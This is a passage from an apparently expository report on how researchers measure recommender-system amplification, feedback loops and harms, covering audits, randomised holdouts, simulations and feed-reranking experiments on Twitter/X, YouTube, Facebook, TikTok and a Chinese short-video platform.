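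Hosseinmardi and colleagues list other limits. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, and nobody can rerun the earlier version, so older claims about radicalisation may have been true when people made them. The records exclude viewing on phones, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and about 20% of videos had no partisanship score. The scores measure only political leaning, so the experiment doesn't cover self-harm or dangerous diets.

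### Twitter's randomised holdout

A platform, unlike an outsider, can switch off the ranking for randomly chosen users. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it exempted 1% of users worldwide, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed in reverse chronological order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. The two groups contained 11.6 million and 46.5 million users respectively, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

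The study measures reach, the number of people who encountered at least one tweet from a given set. A user had encountered a tweet if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second:

amplification = (share of ranked users reached ÷ share of holdout users reached − 1) × 100%

If a party's tweets reached 6% of ranked users in a day and 3% of holdout users, its amplification would be 100%.

From April to August 2020, the researchers tracked tweets from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. The ranking amplified every major party. In every country except Germany, it amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than the largest left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Parties on the far left and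 far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones, which doesn't fit the idea that ranking favours extremes.

Part of the increase for all parties may have little to do with politics. Unlike the holdout's timeline, the ranked timeline included tweets from accounts that users didn't follow. If ranking made people scroll for longer, they would also see more tweets of every kind. Reach also counts someone who saw one tweet the same as someone who saw 50.

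The difference between left and right disappeared when Huszár and colleagues looked at individual politicians. This can happen because a party's amplification also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose every politician reaches ten people without ranking and 20 with it, so each one's amplification is 100%. If two politicians from one party reach the same ten people without ranking but a combined 40 people with it, their party's amplification is 300%. If two from another party have no overlap in either case, they reach 20 people without ranking and 40 with it, so their party's amplification is 100%.

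Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but holdout users still saw tweets that users with ranked timelines had shared, which probably made the measured differences smaller than the true ones. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons between the groups to improve the ranking, so the treatment kept changing.

The holdout also can't show why the right got more amplification. CSMaP's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* suggests that people who reply to or quote a politician's post to ridicule it may be promoting it, if the ranking treats their responses as interest. In that case, the ranking caused the extra exposure by responding to users' mockery. A rule that stopped rewarding hostile replies might remove the gap without anyone having to decide which party deserves more reach.

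### When the chronological feed is not neutral

Newer experiments on X (formerly Twitter) raise doubts about the chronological baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia, the ranked feed showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, but switching back to the chronological feed had little effect on whom they followed.

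A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, and earlier ranking can influence which accounts those are. Suppose activists' posts make up 4% of a user's ranked feed and 2% of her chronological one, a ratio of 2.0. She then follows several activists she found through the ranked feed, and the shares rise to 4.5% and 3%. The ratio falls to 1.5 even though both feeds now show her more activists' posts. Twitter's holdout avoided much of this problem because its members had never had a ranked timeline.

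The problem also affects the largest recent audit with simulated accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. GPT-4o, a language model, simulated 14 personas based on census and political survey data, and selected whether each account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account used both the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed.

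| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification in For You | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +5.4 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +3.5 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −0.4 |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +4.5 |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +1.5 |

The figure for left-leaning posts could be due to chance. Toxic posts had the highest amplification ratio, but they were rare to begin with, so amplifying them added much less to the feed than amplifying political posts did. Reporting only the ratio can make a small change in the feed look like the largest one.

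The averages also hide differences between left- and right-leaning personas. The ranking amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning personas and by about zero for right-leaning ones. It amplified right-leaning posts by more than a fifth for both groups, and reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning personas. The extra right-leaning posts shown to left-leaning personas suggest that the ranking does not simply give people more of what they agree with.

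Morosini and colleagues point out that these are differences between two whole feeds, because For You includes posts from strangers and Following doesn't. The accounts also chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so another recommender partly shaped the chronological baseline. If those suggestions leaned right, the true effect of X's choices would be larger than the table shows. All the accounts were new, and the data came from the weeks after an election, an unusual period.

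The design is better at separating a user's characteristics from her behaviour. Each persona ran on 80 accounts with identical instructions, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. Any systematic difference between those accounts should come from X's response to the displayed details. The differences were close to zero on average, but for particular personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 13. X may therefore respond to age or gender differently depending on the rest of the profile, although Morosini and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

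*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) observes that such studies don't examine the algorithm's internal components. Even a correct ratio can't show whether extra toxic posts came from how the algorithm selects candidates or from how much weight it gives replies.

### Feeds donated by real users

In a data-donation study, volunteers let researchers record their feeds, for example with a browser extension, or hand over the records a platform keeps on them. The data reflect the volunteers' real interests and years of behaviour. But an ordinary donated feed shows only what one ranking produced for that person, so it has no baseline.

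One solution is to collect both a ranked and a chronological feed from each volunteer. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) uses data from a study that did this on Twitter. The ranked feeds contained more emotional posts and more posts attacking the other side. The volunteers did not necessarily say they preferred these posts.

This matters for the amplification paradox because utility there is measured by what people choose. If people engage with hostile posts they would rather not see, a baseline built from their choices will count those posts as wanted, while a survey-based baseline would count them as amplified. Comparing two feeds for the same person rules out differences between people as an explanation, though the accounts that person follows may still reflect earlier recommendations.

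Volunteers are also a poor source of evidence about rare users. If 1% of people watch far-right videos heavily, a study with 500 donors would include about five of them, and probably fewer, since such people may be less willing to share their data. This is one reason Hosseinmardi and colleagues copied histories from a large existing panel. Researchers also cannot change a donor's past to see what would have happened, as they can with a bot.

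### Could the user have changed the feed?

Some researchers instead ask how much control a user has. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommendation depends on the algorithm, the user's own information and everyone else's data. An auditor cannot separate these influences by looking only at the feed, and so has to change the inputs and see whether the recommendations change.

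Reachability measures the influence of the user's own behaviour. An item is reachable if some permitted change to her history would lead the system to recommend it:

reachability of an item = highest probability of its being recommended, over all permitted changes to the user's history

For instance, the auditor might permit changes to at most five ratings. Akpinar and colleagues give the example of a job seeker who wants to move to another industry. If she is qualified and has changed her searches and profile, but the system still never shows her suitable vacancies, she has too little control over it.

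Stability measures how much other people can influence a user's recommendations. The auditor keeps the user's history fixed, changes the data of a few other users, and records how much the user's recommendations can change. If those few can greatly change the user's feed, it is unstable, and a coordinated group could manipulate it.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends both measures over time. For a user whose feed is full of cat videos, past reachability measures whether she would be seeing something else now if she had rated earlier videos differently. Future reachability measures whether she can get dog videos from now on by responding differently to upcoming videos. The second is harder, because she can react only to what the system shows her along the way.

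In tests of the measures on two recommenders trained on a million film ratings, users had more control over their recommendations with a classic matching model than with a neural network that processes histories in order. However, other people also had more influence on those recommendations with the classic model. Most pairs of users in that model had instability scores near 0 or 1, so one person's ratings tended to have either hardly any effect on another's recommendations or a very large one.

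The results on randomness are confusing. In the experiments, users could multiply a film's chances by up to about 1,000 when the system was nearly deterministic, but rarely by more than ten when it was more random. Yet the conclusion of Sharma and colleagues says that randomness increases reachability. The formula behind the recommendations explains at least part of the experimental result:

chance of recommending a film ∝ exp(β × predicted score)

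A higher β means less randomness. If new ratings raise a film's score by one point, its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or 148, when β is 5, but only by e⁰·⁸, or 2.2, when β is 0.8. A film that starts with one chance in 100,000 still has only about a 0.15% chance after a 148-fold increase. The final probability matters to a user hoping to find that film, so a study of reachability should report it as well as the gain.

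Reachability also assumes that the user knows what to change. The researchers used an optimisation program to find the best ratings, but a real user has to guess. Akpinar and colleagues suggest averaging over random changes instead of taking the best one, which would be closer to the experience of someone who doesn't know how the system works. So even if a different history would have given a user a different feed, that is weak grounds for holding her responsible for the one she got.

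*When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested TikTok's mobile app and found that the feed responded both to how accounts watched and to explicit feedback, so users had some control by the formal definition. In practice, unwanted content could be difficult to get rid of, and the most effective explicit signal, marking a video as "Not Interested", was hard to find in the interface.

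## Feedback loops: measuring a system that trains on its own effects

A recommender that retrains on its users' behaviour learns partly from the effects of its own earlier choices. If it showed a man more football last month, this month's training data will contain more football clicks, even if his interest in the sport hasn't grown. Outsiders can rarely follow this process on a real platform for months, so most researchers simulate it. In a simulation, they can cover years and change one thing at a time, but they have to invent the users.

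Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe the loop with four quantities. At time t, the system uses its model of the user, θₜ, to choose recommendations, aₜ. The user has interests μₜ, which nobody can observe directly, and responds with clicks or other feedback, cₜ. Two updates follow:

θₜ₊₁ depends on θₜ, aₜ and cₜ

μₜ₊₁ may depend on μₜ, aₜ and cₜ

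The first update alone creates a feedback loop, because the user's response changes the model that chooses her next recommendations. With the second update, recommendations can also change her interests, much as beliefs can change in the three-variable model of Stray, Thorburn and Bengani.

### Two topics and a small difference in taste

Take a user who engages with 60% of the football videos she sees and 50% of the travel videos, and whose tastes never change. Her feed starts with equal amounts of both. After each round, the system sets each topic's next share in proportion to the engagement it received, which is its current share times its rate. If p is football's current share, then:

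next football share = 0.6p ÷ (0.6p + 0.5(1 − p))

The ratio of football to travel grows by a factor of 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, in every round. After ten rounds it is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, so football fills 86% of the feed. Travel eventually almost disappears, although she likes it nearly as much as football.

If the system instead reserves 10% of the slots and splits them evenly between the topics, the rule becomes:

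next football share = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6p ÷ (0.6p + 0.5(1 − p))

Football's share now levels off at about 77%, where the formula gives back the same share that went in.

| Round | Football, no reserved slots | Football, 10% of slots split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 5 | 71% | 66% |
| 10 | 86% | 73% |
| 20 | 97% | 77% |
| Long run | 100% | 77% |

The runaway growth happens because the system counts engagement without adjusting for how often it showed each topic. If it used engagement per video shown, football's share of the feed would be 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or 55%, and would stay there.

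After five rounds, the two versions are only five percentage points apart, so researchers running a short study could easily mistake a loop that will level off for one that won't.

### When a loop degenerates

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. The degeneracy is strong if the interests move away for good, and weak if they pass every limit at some point but may come back. A share of a feed can't exceed 100%, so we apply the test to odds instead. In the first version of the example, the odds of football against travel grow without limit, so the loop degenerates. In the second version, they settle at about 3.4 to 1.

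The simplest case in the paper is a single item that the system keeps showing, with interest that changes by a fixed rule:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b

Here k is how strongly current interest affects the next change, and b is a constant drift. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. With k = −0.5 and b = 1, it goes from 0 to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. With k = 0.5 and b = −1, the balance point is also 2, but it is unstable. A user who starts at 2.2 goes to 2.3, 2.45 and 2.68 and keeps rising. One who starts at 1.8 keeps falling, so two people with almost the same initial interest can end up at opposite extremes.

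Jiang and colleagues proved that when interests also change by chance, it is roughly enough for weak degeneracy that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. Weak degeneracy is therefore a loose test. If clicking on a song makes someone a little tired of it, her interest will keep returning to a moderate level, but given infinite time, random changes will still push it past any limit.

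They also simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 steps. The more interested she was in an item, the more likely she was to click on it. A click moved her interest by a small amount specific to that item, and ignoring the item moved it equally far the other way. They tried five recommenders, and with four of them both the feed and her strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. A recommender with perfect knowledge of her current interests led to faster degeneration than two that learned by trial and error. Random recommendations also led to some degeneration, but much more slowly.

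Randomness therefore helps less here than in the football example. Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed recommender sped up degeneration, because the recommender came across items that reinforced interest faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration down again. The reserved slots work in the football example because only exposure can escalate there. In this simulation, every showing, even a random one, can also change the user's interests.

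The best remedy was to keep adding new items, so that the system didn't have to show any one item indefinitely, but this stopped degeneration only for recommenders that kept exploring. It may also help less on a real platform than it seems to. TikTok gets new videos constantly, but many cover the same topics, and a user's interest in extreme diets could keep growing even if she never saw the same video twice.

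### More alike without any change in taste

In an early simulation, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) showed that feedback loops can distort behaviour even when nobody's tastes change. Their paper, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, uses "algorithmic confounding" to describe how logs mix up what people like with what the system showed them.

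The simulation had 100 users with fixed preferences, and ten new items arrived each round. Each user picked one item per round based on her own preferences and the item's rank. An item in tenth place had only 16% of the pull it would have had in first place.

Chaney and colleagues tested each recommender in two ways, training it only once or retraining it after every round. They then measured how far each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar other user, using the Jaccard index:

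overlap = items both users chose ÷ items either user chose

Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. The baseline was the overlap under an ideal recommender with access to everyone's true preferences. When a recommender was trained only once, overlap rose slightly above this baseline and then returned to it. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users' choices more alike than the ideal one did. This excess overlap kept growing, but users did not benefit correspondingly more from their choices. Those who benefited least tended to be users whose choices had moved closest to their neighbour's.

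Confounded logs can also bias tests of new recommenders. Many tests check whether a system can predict choices in old data, but an earlier recommender influenced those choices. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour systems that resemble that earlier recommender. This bias also applies to tests on MovieLens, a popular set of film ratings from a site that recommends films.

### Individual and collective diversity

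Later simulations start from real records and let users ignore the recommender. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two years of shopping. Any such simulation needs four ingredients:

- A choice model determines what people buy on their own. Here, 40% of the products a customer considered were popular with everyone, 40% came from her own past purchases, and 20% were new to her.
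- An adoption rate sets how often she picks from the recommender's list of 20 products instead. The researchers tried six rates from 0 to 1.
- A retraining schedule determines when the system learns from new purchases, in this case once a month.
- The metrics track the outcome. The main one was the Gini coefficient, which measured how unevenly purchases were spread over products, both for each customer and for all customers together.

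By the end, individual customers' purchases were spread more evenly at full adoption than at zero, with Gini coefficients 11% to 35% lower depending on the algorithm. But with most algorithms, all customers' combined purchases became more concentrated, and collective diversity fell by up to 28%.

These results are compatible. If ten people each buy one product, all different, and then all switch to the same five products, each person buys a wider range but the group's range falls from ten products to five. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

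In this simulation, whether the feedback loop made customers' purchases more alike depended on the algorithm. LightGCN, which learns from the network of customers and products, raised the average overlap between customers' purchases by up to 110%, and at full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular products. NeuMF, the most accurate system in the test, lowered the overlap by up to 33%.

A few months later, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, added listening records from the music service Last.fm and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about individuals. At the end of the two simulated years, higher adoption still generally went with more varied individual consumption, clearly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon. But when the researchers followed users over time at a fixed adoption rate, individual diversity fell at every rate. Invented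 Gini coefficients show how both can be true (a higher number means less even consumption):

| Adoption rate | Early in the simulation | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Full | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Reading down the last column, recommendations seem to increase diversity. Reading across either row, diversity falls.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent increase in diversity is illusory and that the loop narrows consumption in the long run. The second claim goes too far, because diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody took any recommendations. The recommender can't have caused that fall. Its effect is the difference between the rows of the invented table, where full adoption goes with more diversity at both points in time.

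The choice model probably explains part of the decline. A simulated user compares products by their overall popularity, plus random noise. Her own tastes affect her choice mainly through the past purchases on her list of candidates. Products that she has bought or that are already popular are therefore more likely to come up again.

The measure may account for more of it. The coefficient covers a user's whole history and can rise as purchases accumulate. For example, a shopper might always buy coffee half the time and something she has never bought before the other half. After two purchases, one of each kind, her Gini coefficient is 0. After 20 it is 0.41, although her habits haven't changed. Like normalised entropy, the measure ignores products she never buys.

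The collective results on Amazon are more reliable because the comparisons across adoption rates and over time agree. Under SpectralCF, another network-based algorithm, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. Averaged over all the algorithms, the coefficient also rose over time. On Last.fm, the adoption rate had much less effect on the coefficient.

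### A sleep reminder on a short-video platform

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) looked for a feedback loop among real users by analysing an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. It promoted them to a randomly selected 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the videos' scores for these users.

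The bonus ended once a user had received one reminder, so the campaign changed about one video in a typical daily feed of 400. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During that week, the campaign group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, night-time use was still 3.6% higher. The overall difference stayed at around 1% for six weeks and then faded.

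If the campaign affected only people who received a reminder because of it, their night-time use rose by about 93%, a very large effect for one short video. A simple error is less likely because people who never opened the app at night used it equally in both groups, and both groups spent the same amount of time on live streams, which the bonus did not affect.

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to "forced exploration". In their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it never received the evidence that would have corrected its estimate. The reminders provided that evidence, and the system adjusted these users' feeds after the campaign.

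To detect this adjustment, they separated what the system offered from how users responded:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommendations played

They then compared 38 categories of video. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%, and the increase lasted over the next eight weeks, while the shares of car and military videos fell. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment. People played a larger share of their recommendations in almost every category, but this rise had no clear relationship with closeness to celebrity content. The researchers would have expected such a relationship if the reminders had worked like advertisements for celebrities.

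Random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the evidence for the explanation is weaker. Celebrity entertainment, the category that the system had supposedly underestimated, rose only from 2.03% to 2.06% of recommendations, and more than half of that gain disappeared in the following weeks. Time of day is another possible explanation, because the recommender takes it into account. If late-night feeds contain more games, people who stay up later will see more games even if the system has learned nothing new about them. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help rule this out.

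Luo and colleagues also predicted that the campaign would change feeds most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system's predictions about them would be least certain. The estimates follow this pattern, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The significance tests appear to treat each day of a person's data as a separate observation, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. The main effects on use are large enough to remain significant if this is corrected, but some of the category changes may not be.

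The campaign group's responses may also have altered the control group's feeds, because the recommender trains on everyone's data. Luo and colleagues argue that this would make the measured effects too small, but the problem was probably minor because only 10% of users were in the campaign.

### Changed tastes or revealed ones?

Even if the system did adapt, people may have liked this content all along, or they may have come to like it because they saw more of it. The platform's logs would look much the same either way, with more plays followed by more recommendations of the same kind.

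In the football example, football's share of the user's engagement rises from 55% in the first round to 88% after ten updates, though she still engages with 60% of the football videos she is shown. An analyst would need a record of what the system showed her to see that this rate hasn't changed. With only her clicks, the analyst might mistake the rise for a growing interest in football. Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms log what they show users.

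But suppose that rate had risen to 70%. The system might have become better at picking football videos for her, or she might like football more than before. Researchers could rule out better picking by showing her randomly chosen football videos at the start and again later. To find out whether the recommendations had changed her taste, they would also need to compare her with similar people whose feeds had not filled with football.

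Models in which recommendations change preferences skip this problem by assuming how the change happens. Chee and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, use one to ask whether a system that never recommends harmful content can still lead people to it. Their user either clicks on a recommendation or picks something herself from the whole catalogue, which includes harmful items:

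chance of a harmful choice = chance of ignoring the recommendations × harmful share of her own choices

If tastes are fixed, the system can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. Chee and colleagues proved that recommending whatever the user is most likely to click on is then also the safest policy. This stops being true if her tastes move towards what she watches:

next taste = β × original taste + α × item watched + (1 − α − β) × current taste

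Suppose a platform can recommend either intense dieting videos, which a user clicks on 80% of the time, or cooking videos, which she clicks on 70% of the time. When she doesn't click, she chooses for herself, and 20% of those choices are harmful. If her tastes stay fixed, the dieting videos look safer, with a 4% chance of a harmful choice (0.2 × 0.2) against 6% for cooking (0.3 × 0.2). But if the dieting videos gradually raise the harmful share of her own choices to 40%, while cooking videos lower it to 10%, the chances become 8% and 3%. Recommending dieting videos would then increase harm, but a count of harmful recommendations would stay at zero because the videos themselves aren't harmful.

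Tastes in this model can't grow without limit, because each new taste is an average of existing ones. Chee and colleagues found conditions under which tastes settle at a single point, and tastes settled in all their main film simulations. A feedback loop can therefore do harm even when tastes settle.

The simulations used users' tastes from MovieLens and counted a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or nudity. For science fiction, a policy that anticipated changes in taste led to a harmful choice 3.7% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a policy based on original tastes. It also got more clicks. For fantasy, it did no better than a simpler method that updated tastes but did not plan for how recommendations would change them.

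The film data supplied only the starting tastes. The researchers chose the strength of each influence themselves. In their main setting, which is extreme, half of a user's taste after watching one harmless film comes from that film. They acknowledge that existing datasets can't show how people would have reacted to films they never saw.

### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a result, which is sometimes all a researcher needs. In a simulation by Chaney and colleagues, behaviour became more similar while tastes stayed fixed, so increasingly similar behaviour is not proof that tastes have changed. A model by Chee and colleagues shows that keeping harmful items out of recommendations may not be enough. Neither result measures how common or how large such effects are on a real platform.

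Estimates of a feedback loop's size depend on assumptions about how people behave. Jiang and colleagues assume that every click on an item changes a user's interest in it by the same amount, no matter how often they have clicked before. If people got bored after watching many football videos, the loop might slow down or reverse. A simulation is more convincing when its result holds under different assumptions. Chaney and colleagues' findings held when they changed how much rank affected users' choices. In the film simulations, recommendations mattered less when users' original tastes had more influence. The 2025 study by Barlacchi and colleagues covered a wide range of adoption rates but did not vary how often the system retrained, which they expect to matter.

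Field experiments use real users, but their results vary between platforms. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a retail site, where recommendations increased individual diversity and reduced collective diversity. Most of Barlacchi and colleagues' own simulations had the same result. They also cite research on Spotify in which recommendations made listening less diverse. The retail experiment supports the simulated comparison between adoption rates but provides little evidence about the decline over two years.

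A field experiment could measure the loop more directly if it also controlled which responses the system trains on. A platform could show the sleep reminder to two randomly chosen groups but exclude one group's responses from later training. Both groups would see the same video, so any lasting difference between them would come from the retraining. Luo and colleagues did not have this comparison, which only a platform could run.

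## From exposure to harm: evidence about effects on people

Researchers could not use the simulated accounts that received so many mental health videos on TikTok to measure the videos' effects on mental health. To show that a feed harmed someone, they need information about the person as well as the feed. They can survey people about mood or political attitudes, look for changes in behaviour, or use clinical outcomes such as an eating disorder diagnosis. They also need evidence that the feed caused the change.

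Surveys can cover thousands of people cheaply, but respondents may misjudge or misreport how they feel. Behaviour is ambiguous, since someone who searches for diet pills may be ill or just curious. Clinical outcomes are the most serious, but they are rare and platforms don't normally record them. Whichever measure researchers choose, randomly assigning people to different feeds gives the best evidence of whether the feed caused the effect.

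### Body image and Meta's internal research

In October 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of teenagers on Instagram. According to the version in Deccan Chronicle, *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year how often they felt bad about their bodies after using the app. Its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of what those teenagers saw over three months, looking for "eating disorder adjacent" posts, such as those that judged body types, prominently displayed thighs or buttocks, or dealt with disordered eating.

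Eating-disorder-adjacent posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. A wider range of sensitive content, including risky behaviour and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw. If teenagers in both groups viewed the same number of posts on average, the first group, about a fifth of the sample, received 43% of the eating-disorder-adjacent posts. The average share of these posts across the whole sample, about 4.7%, would not show this difference.

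This is a strong association, but Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish its causal direction. The posts may have made some teenagers feel worse. Teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for such posts, or lingered on them until Instagram recommended more. A new interest in fitness could also have led teenagers both to see more of these posts and to feel worse. Because of the question's wording, the comparison group could have included girls who felt bad about their bodies all day but didn't connect this with Instagram.

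Meta says that since July 2025 it has halved the amount of age-restricted content it shows to teenagers on Instagram. It could test much better whether the content affects how teenagers feel by making such a change for a random half of them first and then repeating the survey. It would also need a better way to measure exposure, because its existing screening tools, designed to catch rule violations, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study.

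Earlier leaks had similar limits. A press account in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) describes a warning in internal research from March 2020 that Instagram's Explore page could send users deep into harmful content. In its notes on other internal slides, about teenage girls, Facebook said that the results reflected participants' perceptions and that the method was not suited to evaluating causal claims. Facebook was right about the method, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

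In another internal project, Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied the effects of stopping Facebook use for a week in 2020. People who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In the filings, US school districts suing Meta allege that it shut the research down after finding causal evidence of harm.

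Legal Reader quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying that the study was a pilot and ended because it failed to overcome expectation effects. People know when they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. This objection is reasonable, but it is also a reason to run a better study. Even a perfect version would show little about the recommender, because quitting Facebook also removes friends' posts, group discussions and advertisements.

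### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Researchers can reduce both problems by changing only the ranking, without telling participants which version they have. Most such experiments have measured political attitudes in adults, so they provide little evidence about teenagers or body image.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site suggested four others. For one group, three of the four took the same side as the previous video, and for the other group two did. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about the policy a week before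 the session and immediately after it.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their attitudes. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The largest exception was a shift of 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), among moderates who started with a conservative video about the minimum wage. The experiments could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04. They also found effects of the starting video among moderates, so the survey could detect persuasion.

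However, the difference between the two groups' viewing was small. Among participants with strong views, the slanted version raised the share of chosen videos from their own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives, or between a quarter and a half of one video over four choices. The fourth experiment used a stronger treatment, assigning people to watch a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Watching increasingly extreme videos had no detectable effect on their views about the minimum wage. This is better evidence against a quick rabbit-hole effect, though only for one ordinary policy issue.

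An earlier experiment changed real feeds for much longer, three months around the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to demote posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Among the 23,377 participants, like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of the treated group's feed, against 53.7% of the control group's. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

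Treated users saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but probably only three or four of those were about politics, since political posts made up 6.9% of the typical Facebook user's feed. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. The experiment therefore tested a large change in whose posts people saw and a much smaller change in how much political hostility they saw.

A companion experiment replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and also found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues may help explain this result, because it found that switching to a ranked feed changed people's views while switching away from one had no comparable effect. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, seven weeks on the ranked feed moved views on policy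 and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues think this asymmetry arises because people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. If so, an experiment that turns the ranking off cannot measure the effect of having turned it on. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who stuck with the default, which could explain part of the asymmetry. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarisation or well-being.

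Other researchers have reordered feeds with browser extensions, which don't require the platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. A language model identified political posts with anti-democratic content, and the extension moved these up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts became less polarised and felt less anger and sadness for a while, while those who saw more became more polarised and had more negative emotions.

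*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and longest of these independent experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants. One ranking promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from sources across the political spectrum.

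On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, enough to reverse about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. Part of the reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect might have been larger if it had also changed feeds on phones.

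The result is only moderately secure, because it was significant at the 5% level and was one of ten main outcomes. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues was sensitive enough to detect an effect of this size in its sample, so the results probably differ more because of which posts the researchers moved than because of the number of participants.

Well-being, measured with five statements from a World Health Organization questionnaire such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits", did not change detectably in the six-month experiment. But none of the rankings specifically targeted posts about dieting or self-harm, and all the participants were adults, so we can't tell from this result whether such posts harm the teenagers in Meta's study.

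### Large effects on a few people

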